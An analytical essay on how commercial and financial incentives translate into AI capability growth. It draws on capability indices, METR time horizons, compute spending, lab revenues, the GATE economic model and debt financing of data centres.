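# Economic, military and institutional incentives and the pace of AI capability growth

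## What to measure: how an incentive becomes a capability

The pace of AI capability growth is how quickly AI systems get better at answering hard questions, finishing long pieces of work and avoiding mistakes. These systems are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and then from practice at tasks. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable ones, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They run their models on special chips in data centres, many of which belong to hyperscalers, much larger cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent).

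"Compute" means the processing power of those chips. Labs use it to train models, run experiments and serve users (called inference). So far, more compute has fairly reliably led to better models. Compute is also very expensive, so the speed of improvement depends on who will pay for it, and many of the people paying (customers, shareholders, ministries, armies) have no particular interest in AI research.

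### From a reward to a model

A reward improves a model only if somebody turns it into money, the money into chips and staff, and the chips and staff into a better model. Anthropic's past year shows how this happens. Around the end of 2025 its coding agents, models that carry out a job in many steps using tools, became good enough for programmers to hand over whole projects, and customers paid for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that growing revenue keeps investors willing to fund more chips, and that because Anthropic sells its models for more than they cost to run, the surplus also helps to pay for training the next ones. The company spent $433 million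 on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the figure for the third quarter of 2026 alone at nearly $10 billion.

Companies also use money to recruit researchers. When Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and, according to Epoch AI, delivered soup to some of them by hand. He also promised them compute, which was probably part of the attraction because researchers can't test many ideas without chips.

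Permission is harder to buy because it depends on laws, officials and the public. A lab can also choose to hold itself back. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

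Inside the lab, chips and people go into training runs, experiments and data. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu report that the final run, which produces the released model, takes less than half of the research compute. Before that run, a lab uses compute on trial runs of various sizes, on synthetic data (material that models generate for training) and on models it never releases. An outside reward can therefore speed up capability growth by funding more experiments, including ones that fail, and this spending is much less visible than a new data centre.

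### Two measures of pace

Pace here means how fast capability grows at the frontier, which is the best model at each date. No single test can track it for long, because models soon reach the top of the scale. Two measures are meant to avoid this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, into one score. According to Epoch AI, it draws on over three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four results per model. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Because the units are arbitrary, only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful.

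In Epoch AI's data to the start of September 2026, the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models of the older kind had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI puts the break in April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Both analyses show an acceleration, but its size depends on where one splits the series. Individual scores are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5, which has the highest score in the September 2026 data at 162.5, has a 90% range of about six and a half points, more than five months of progress at the current rate. A lead of one or two points is therefore almost no evidence that one model is more capable than another.

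The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it: the 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

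P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert takes, b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It does not describe how long the model can run by itself, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that agents usually finish much faster than people do.

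From 2019 to early 2025, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Wiblin puts the pace since mid-2024 at a doubling every four months, or a factor of eight a year. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% from October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

The models have outgrown the tasks used to measure them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite took a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that time estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,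 Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The exponential trend continues on work that a computer can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

A subtler problem with reading a doubling time as a speed is that some doublings may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. On the horizons Lee lists, the frontier crossed most of that easy range as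 it rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. If Fithian is right, some of the growth in those years was easy to achieve, and the growth since then is more impressive than the doubling times suggest.

Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the METR chart with OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI. The length of real tasks that the models could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. The ECI has the same weakness. In a November 2026 test from Epoch AI's *Publications*, six models, including the two at the top of the index, tried real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met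 the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These objections weaken claims about what AI can replace more than claims about whether progress has sped up. Both measures are usable for judging the pace of progress, though they mostly cover checkable work. Zvi's *AI #197* mentions another measure, proposed by OpenAI, which is the perplexity of its base models, or roughly how badly they predict text before any further training.

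### Whose reward is it?

*How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes how labs have fought to beat one another's time-horizon scores on the METR chart, while Wall Street investors study the same chart for signs of a slowdown. This makes it hard to tell whether a lab that pushes for a record wants the admiration of other researchers or its next funding round.

Outside incentives are rewards and penalties from customers, investors, armed forces, governments or the public. Research incentives are those that researchers and labs set for each other or themselves, such as being first with a result, holding a record, prestige and belief in the mission. Some cases are easy to classify. Volunteers who compete in public to train a small language model as fast as possible are responding to research incentives, since they have no customers. A company that buys a coding agent to save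 on wages creates an outside incentive, since it has no stake in who publishes first.

Salaries are harder to classify. A researcher at Meta may care mostly about the problem and the opinion of colleagues, but an advertising business pays for the salary and the chips, and its shareholders expect a return. A workable rule is to ask what would disappear if the outsiders stopped paying. The salary and most of the compute would, so they count as outside incentives even when the researcher has other motives. The researcher would still choose between problems that look the same to a customer, so that choice counts as a research incentive.

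The rule doesn't settle every case. Wiblin gives three reasons why labs put so much effort into coding: programs are easy to check, the market is large because programmers earn a lot, and better coding models speed up the labs' own research. The market is an outside incentive, and the ease of checking is a fact about the technology. Labs want faster research for themselves, but they also expect to sell it.

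### What spending buys

For compute, at least, the contribution of money can be worked out with an accounting identity:

growth of frontier compute = growth of spending × growth of compute per dollar × growth of the frontier labs' share of all compute

Each term is a yearly factor, so 1.7 means 70% more. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers are raising their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres) by about 70% a year, and AI chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year. The first two terms then give 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21, so the new compute added each year is about 2.2 times the previous year's. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for two thirds of that growth and better chips for the rest.

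The compute of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the estimate is a little low. One possible reason is that it assumes a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, while Wiblin describes the long-run trend as a 30% yearly fall in the price of compute. If the price falls by 30%, a dollar buys 43% more, which raises the estimate to 2.4. Hyperscalers may also have moved more of their budgets from buildings and ordinary servers into AI chips.

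The third term is the growth in a frontier lab's share of the world's compute, most of which frontier labs don't use. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so its share grew by about a third. Such growth can continue only while there is compute that the frontier labs have yet to take over. This term is easy to count twice, because a single lab's spending growth (about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI) already includes its growing share. Spending growth should therefore be combined only with the compute-per-dollar term.

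The identity is true by definition, so we can't infer causes from it. Better chips, for example, result partly from earlier spending on chips.

### Better methods

Labs also improve their models through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates this progress by comparing the rise in capability with the compute used for each model, and separating the gain due to extra compute from the gain due to better software.

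The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest, shows on a small scale how an incentive becomes a capability. The task and hardware stay fixed, and only the training method may change. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. Most of those hours went into ideas that didn't work.

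At a frontier lab, finding out that an idea doesn't work can take a great many chips. Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on compute for experiments, which is bought with the same money. The dependence is only partial because good ideas can come from anywhere and, as the speedrun shows, people will do some of this work without pay.

AI itself now does some of this work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, The Indian Express reports. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research. METR puts the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted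 most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders largely can't check it. If the figure is even roughly right, capability growth can speed up considerably without a matching increase in training budgets. Money still matters, because AI systems that do research also need chips.

### Pass-through, and what it does to dates

Pass-through is the share of a change in incentive or spending that ends up as a change in capability. It is usually well below 100% because some of the change is lost at every step, partly through higher prices. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose a lab has 60% more to spend and rents everything at the new price. It gets 1.6 / 1.3 = 1.23 times the compute, or 23% more, so the pass-through from money to compute is a bit under 40%.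 More is lost between compute and capability, because the lab uses part of the extra compute to serve customers and some of its experiments fail.

What survives can shift an input's level or its growth rate. A level shift is a one-time change in the amount of an input, such as when a single large grant doubles a lab's compute. A growth shift is a lasting change in how fast the input grows. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a one-time multiplication by k brings every later milestone forward by the same ln k / ln g years. A growth shift brings near milestones forward only a little and distant ones by more. The table starts from growth of 2.2 times a year and compares a one-time doubling of compute with a lasting rise in growth to 2.5 times a year.

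| Compute needed, relative to today | Years at 2.2× a year | Years after a one-time doubling | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 times | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

The doubling saves about ten and a half months in every row, but the faster growth rate saves less than five months in the first row and about fourteen in the last. Big one-off changes therefore matter most over the next two or three years, while whether growth rates hold matters more over a decade.

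In practice, a one-time gain can affect the growth rate. Doubling compute once lets a lab run more experiments every year from then on, which may speed up algorithmic progress for as long as there are good ideas left to test. It can also be hard to tell a temporary burst from a lasting growth shift while it is happening. Anthropic's faster progress has lasted about a year, and a year of scores fits both about equally well.

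## Estimating the commercial incentive

Labs pay for chips and experiments mainly with money from buyers, who pay for work that models do now, and investors, who pay for a share of what models may earn later. How much both can offer ultimately depends on wages, because a company will rarely pay more for a machine than for a person who does the same job. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts global wages at about $50 trillion a year. According to Keep the Future Human, a website that opposes the race to build human-level AI, replacing workers appeals to labs because employers will pay thousands of dollars a year to do it, while workers won't pay that much for a productivity tool.

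### From wages to a seller's profit

Sellers of AI can collect only part of those wages. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

yearly profit = world wages × share of the work AI can do × price of AI as a fraction of the wage × profit margin

Suppose AI can do a tenth of all paid work, competition pushes its price down to a fifth of the wage, and half of the revenue is profit. Buyers then spend $1 trillion a year on work that used to cost them $5 trillion, and sellers make $500 billion, so buyers keep most of the gain. All three shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well.

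The last two factors depend on competition. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004), a study of the drug industry, describes a simple model of it. The firm with the best product competes with a runner-up that would sell at cost rather than lose the customer. If the best product is λ times as good, its maker can charge at most λ times the cost, so its profit on each dollar of sales is 1 − 1/λ. A firm whose product is 25% better keeps 20 cents of each dollar, and a firm whose product is twice as good keeps 50. In this model a seller's margin depends on its lead over the next-best product, so if every lab's models become more useful at the same rate, customers get the benefit.

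AI prices have been falling roughly as one would expect from such competition. In September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Anthropic says it preserved its margins, partly because its models became cheaper to run. The bigger threat to margins may come from models that are merely good enough. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, treats their future market share as one of the main uncertainties.

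### What drug companies do when a market grows

Large potential profits speed up progress only if companies respond to them. That response is hard to measure because good products create large markets, so a correlation between sales and innovation could mean that either one causes the other.

Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boom. They worked out how much each age group used each category of drug and held those patterns fixed, so their measure of market size changed only with the population and its income. As the baby boomers grew older, the markets for young people's drugs shrank and the markets for middle-aged people's drugs grew, for reasons unrelated to progress in pharmacology. They then counted the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in each category.

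When the potential market was 1% larger, about 4% more new drugs appeared, excluding generics (copies of drugs whose patents have run out). For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4–6%. These percentages are large because potential market size is an index based on age and income, and actual sales rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the index. Innovation was therefore roughly proportional to actual sales. New active ingredients responded most strongly to the current market and to the market five years later. Since a drug takes 10–15 years to get from research to approval, companies must have been acting on demand that was 10–20 years away.

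Later work found a much weaker response. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, estimate an elasticity of 0.23, meaning that a 1% larger market brings 0.23% more new drugs. They used worldwide deaths from the relevant diseases and countries' GDP to separate cause from effect. They put earlier estimates at around 0.5. If a market grows tenfold, an elasticity of 1 gives ten times as many new products, 0.5 gives about three times as many, and 0.23 gives only 1.7 times as many.

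I would use these studies for AI only as evidence that the response is positive and probably less than proportional. There are a few reasons for caution:

- Both studies count products, and a count doesn't measure how much better the products are. Acemoglu and Linn themselves note that the extra drugs may be less valuable than the average one.
- Some of the response in the American study may come from companies moving researchers from one disease to another. AI as a whole can't grow in that way, except by drawing people and money from other industries.
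- A patent protects a drug for years. According to the share prospectus that OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) quotes, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A short lead is worth less, but it also forces a company to keep improving.
- Nobody has a baby boom for AI. The market has grown largely because the models improved, which is exactly the reverse causation that the drug studies had to remove.

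### How much investment GATE finds worthwhile

Another approach is to calculate how much investment the prize would justify. Epoch AI did this with GATE, a model of the world economy. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to spend on AI, with the aim of giving people the most valuable consumption over the long run. The model works as a loop:

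1. **Investment buys effective compute**, which is raw processing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The planner can buy chips or pay for research on better chips and better algorithms. A better algorithm improves every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
2. **Compute automates tasks.** The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, though running a model for longer can make up for some missing training. The rest of the compute runs the models, and the planner gets more "digital workers" by assigning more of it to a task.
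3. **Digital and human workers produce output**, together with buildings, machines and other capital. The tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest.
4. **Output funds more investment**, and the loop starts again.

In step 2, nothing happens until effective compute C passes a threshold C₀. From there the automated share of tasks follows

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

where f₀ is the share at the start and T is the compute needed to automate everything. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore automates the same additional share of tasks.

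Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, puts the planner's optimal spending on AI at more than 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Potlogea and Ho later reported an optimum of $25 trillion for 2025 alone, or half of all wages. The planner spends this money long before most of the benefits arrive because reaching full automation a little earlier is worth so much.

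Three assumptions have a large influence on this result.

The first is about adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding in a hurry. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

In GATE, adding 10% to the stock of compute costs about a third more than normal, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. The model starts from roughly $200 billion a year of spending on compute, so if spending jumped to many trillions, most of the money would go to the extra cost of expanding quickly. But the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 while the price of chips per unit of compute kept falling. These adjustment costs therefore look too steep for recent years, and $25 trillion in GATE buys far fewer chips than it would at today's prices. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch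 AI, also calls its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

Optimal investment also depends on investors' beliefs about automation. By default, the planner knows that enough compute will automate every task, and how much that takes. Potlogea and Ho tried a version in which the planner sees a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. In this version the planner also undervalues research, as a company does when its rivals can copy its results. Optimal investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Undervaluing research alone had barely changed the initial investment, so most of the fall came from doubt about how far automation would go.

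The remaining assumption is about how well tasks can substitute for one another. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and the people doing the other 70% carry on as before. The economy's combined labour input then rises by 73% with GATE's default setting, but by only 7% with the strictest setting the model offers. Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter settings usually still allow growth to take off within five years, presumably because the planner expects AI to take over the other tasks soon. Golub objects that the setting stays fixed, even though how people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves.

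GATE's figure also estimates what AI is worth to everybody, which is more than a company can collect. The model has no competing firms and no prices. Its adjustment for undervalued research doesn't fix this, because it leaves out the customers' share of the gains from the chips themselves. Some of the outputs are also hard to believe. The hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by its default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho also consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises people to treat the results as qualitative. I agree, and I think the useful qualitative result is that large investments can make sense well before AI can do most jobs, if investors think it eventually will.

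### What companies spend and earn

Actual spending is large but far below GATE's optimum. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to spend $957 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. For 2027 it forecasts over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These sums are 0.9% and 1.4% of world output, which is about $110 trillion, and some of the money goes to things other than AI. In the more cautious version of GATE, the optimum is 15% of world output, about 17 times the 2026 figure.

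Potlogea and Ho lean toward the conclusion that the world is investing far too little. But investors may doubt that full automation is coming, or that they will be allowed to keep the profits if it does. Potlogea and Ho include future regulation and taxes among the possible reasons for low investment, but they can't say which reason matters most.

The revenue of the two best-known labs gives a better idea of what buyers pay today. The table uses figures from *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026), *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) and the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

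| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating result, second quarter | $1.0 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss |
| Operating result, third quarter | $0.6 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

The revenues aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts. It also reported a much larger net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which is an accounting effect of its rising valuation, which increases the value of notes that investors can convert into its shares.

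At the third-quarter pace, the two labs together are earning about $108 billion a year. That is 0.2% of the world's wages, so they have plenty of room to grow if models can do more of the work people are paid to do.

Investors are paying for much more than current earnings. The Romanian report *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (Playtech, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate that Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at about $1.4 trillion. That is around 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and 140 times its adjusted operating profit.

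### Is it a bubble?

The case for a bubble starts with the gap between spending and revenue. Suppose the equipment the nine cloud companies buy in 2026 loses 30% of its value each year, as compute does in GATE, and investors want a 10% return. The equipment must then bring in about $380 billion, after running costs, in its first full year. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn less than a third of that, and only part of their revenue goes to cloud companies. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because buildings last longer than chips and companies like Meta can earn money from AI without selling it, for instance by targeting advertisements better. Still, AI revenue has to grow a lot for the spending to pay off.

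AI revenue might not keep growing. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs, doubts that most of Anthropic's customers are growing faster or saving money because of their AI spending. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that some of OpenAI's business customers are demanding clearer returns. Researchers are starting to find effects on productivity in US economic data, but CNAS describes these analyses as contested. Disappointed customers can leave quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent is close to saturation,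 which would make it hard for the company to pay for the compute it has ordered.

Thin profits are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It lost money because it spent so much on developing new models. Arguably, this development is a normal cost of staying in business when models go out of date within months. But when OnlyCFO counted half of research and development as a cost of serving customers, the margin fell to 55.5%, which is still healthy. OpenAI is in a worse position. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company also expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027, even with revenue of $105 billion.

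The usual defence of the investors is that they are buying an option, meaning a chance at a large gain later for a limited stake now. Imagine that the $957 billion earns back only half its cost through ordinary business. A 5% chance of a prize worth $10 trillion would cover the rest, and $10 trillion is a fifth of one year's wages. Anthropic seems to be selling its shares partly on this basis. In Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. (Fear of losing to rivals is a separate motive from the size of the prize.)

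I find the option argument plausible but too flexible, since a big enough imagined prize can justify any amount of spending. It also works only if investors can stop when the news is bad. Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, so that contract is much like an option. But Anthropic has to pay for other capacity even if it doesn't use it, and its total commitments come to about $895 billion.

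The pace of capability growth depends much more on whether investors keep funding AI than on whether they eventually get their money back, because chips that turn out to be a bad investment can still train models. Disappointing revenue is one of the more likely reasons investors would stop.

### Better models or more use?

Capital expenditure is an overestimate of the incentive to improve AI, because some of it pays for running existing models more. A customer who runs the same model twice as often creates demand for data centres, but doesn't directly make any model better.

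Sales figures mix the two kinds of demand. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much at the end of September 2026 as a year earlier, and the number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. Some of this growth probably came from customers finding more uses for the models they already had. But customers also move to new models very quickly, as the 80% figure shows. Lower costs for a given task may be one reason, but quality seems to matter too. Zvi links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's looked better.

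The way labs divide their compute is more informative. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Customers wanted more compute than Anthropic could provide, so it could have sold more by doing less research. It chose not to, which suggests that it expects better models to be worth more than the sales it gave up. OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025, when it spent $19.2 billion on research and development. Its cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of running models for users, was $7.5 billion.

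These two labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year on better models, compared with almost a trillion dollars of capital expenditure by the cloud companies. Other companies, including Google and Meta, also spend money on better models, but the difference is still large.

Anthropic's accounts also allow a crude estimate of how research spending follows revenue. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold and its spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. That is an elasticity of 0.6, or about 50% more research compute for each doubling of revenue. The estimate covers one company in one exceptional year, and because Anthropic orders much of its compute 12–18 months ahead, the spending partly reflects what it and its investors expected to earn. The elasticity also measures spending on research, whereas the drug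 studies measured new products. If research has diminishing returns, the elasticity of capability with respect to revenue is below 0.6.

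## Checking whether money can become compute

A lab with eager customers and investors still needs chips. Somebody must pay for the chips and the buildings that house them before they earn anything, and factories and power companies then need time to deliver. In the meantime, a lab can grow only by taking over compute that other people are using now. The amount it could still take over is its headroom. Even a strong incentive can fail to get a lab more compute at any of these points.

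### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, at a time when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since agreed to provide. They arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. The largest piece is a chip lease, which works like this:

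1. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo commit $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Broadcom produces. Together they draw more than a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies.
3. Anthropic rents the chips for five years, and its rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers what most of the lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

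The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the chips they could seize. They fall into three groups:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders also get their money back last, so the guarantee is worth at most the 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, which Anthropic could afford. The guarantee probably matters more for how much Anthropic could borrow. Insurers and pension funds buy mostly investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, and most of this lease qualified because Broadcom guaranteed it, according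 to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Anthropic has no published rating. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that Blackstone, another of the lenders, expects Anthropic to fall one notch short of investment grade.

So lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic's credit alone for about 13% of the money, and wanted an older company's backing for the rest. The data centres follow the same pattern. Five projects raised $15.2 billion for buildings that Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack can't pay. Even with Google's backing, the debt for one project, listed as Lake Mariner in Epoch AI's table, carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late.

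The lenders and suppliers want to do this on a much larger scale. Apollo (2026) describes the chip lease as the first deal on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion. In October 2026 banks and Blackstone agreed to finance a second lease for Anthropic, worth $63 billion. Broadcom's guarantee is weaker this time, covering the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and other lenders would lose $13.75 billion.

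Broadcom earns money by selling AI chips, so a collapse in AI demand would force it to pay out on these guarantees just as its own sales fell. The chips would also be hard to rent to anyone else, because fewer customers can use TPUs than Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, points out that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

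### Cash flow and the autumn selloff

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres from their earnings. Their capital expenditure was a little over a third of operating cash flow (the cash their ordinary business brings in) between 2018 and 2021, and 45% in 2022–2025. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that ICICI Bank Research projects 90% for 2026 and 104% for 2027. Above 100%, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings even if they pay nothing to shareholders.

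Some companies already spend more cash than their operations generate. In the third quarter of 2026, the gap was $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. A European fine accounts for part of Alphabet's shortfall. A few years of negative cash flow doesn't necessarily mean the investment has failed, because companies pay for chips upfront and earn the money back over several years. The rating agency S&P expects the hyperscalers' cash flow to recover by 2029. Until then, the pace of building depends partly on lenders' views of AI, which can change within weeks.

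They began to do so in October. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* analysed 110 bonds and found that the extra interest investors want over safe bonds rose in three months by a median of 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects, but by only 0.18 for the major cloud companies. Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, now yield about 17.5%, yet the company expects to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan, which is secured by chips. Lenders seem to be avoiding weak borrowers more than AI in general.

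This qualifies Epoch AI's August conclusion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That conclusion still looks right for the biggest companies, and for 2027. According to CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*, investors expect little change in 2027 because many projects are already under way, but they see more danger for 2028–2030. Finance is closer to limiting smaller developers. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* describes a project that needs a 12% return and faces borrowing costs close to that, which leaves almost no profit. At the time of that report, lenders' caution had not yet forced anyone to withdraw a major deal.

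Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its income. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the company had $54.6 billion of computing commitments it couldn't cancel. By November 2026 it was reporting total commitments of $895.4 billion, a broader measure that includes some spending it can cancel. That total is less alarming because the commitments run to 2045. About $70 billion falls due in the next twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover two years of payments at the $70 billion rate.

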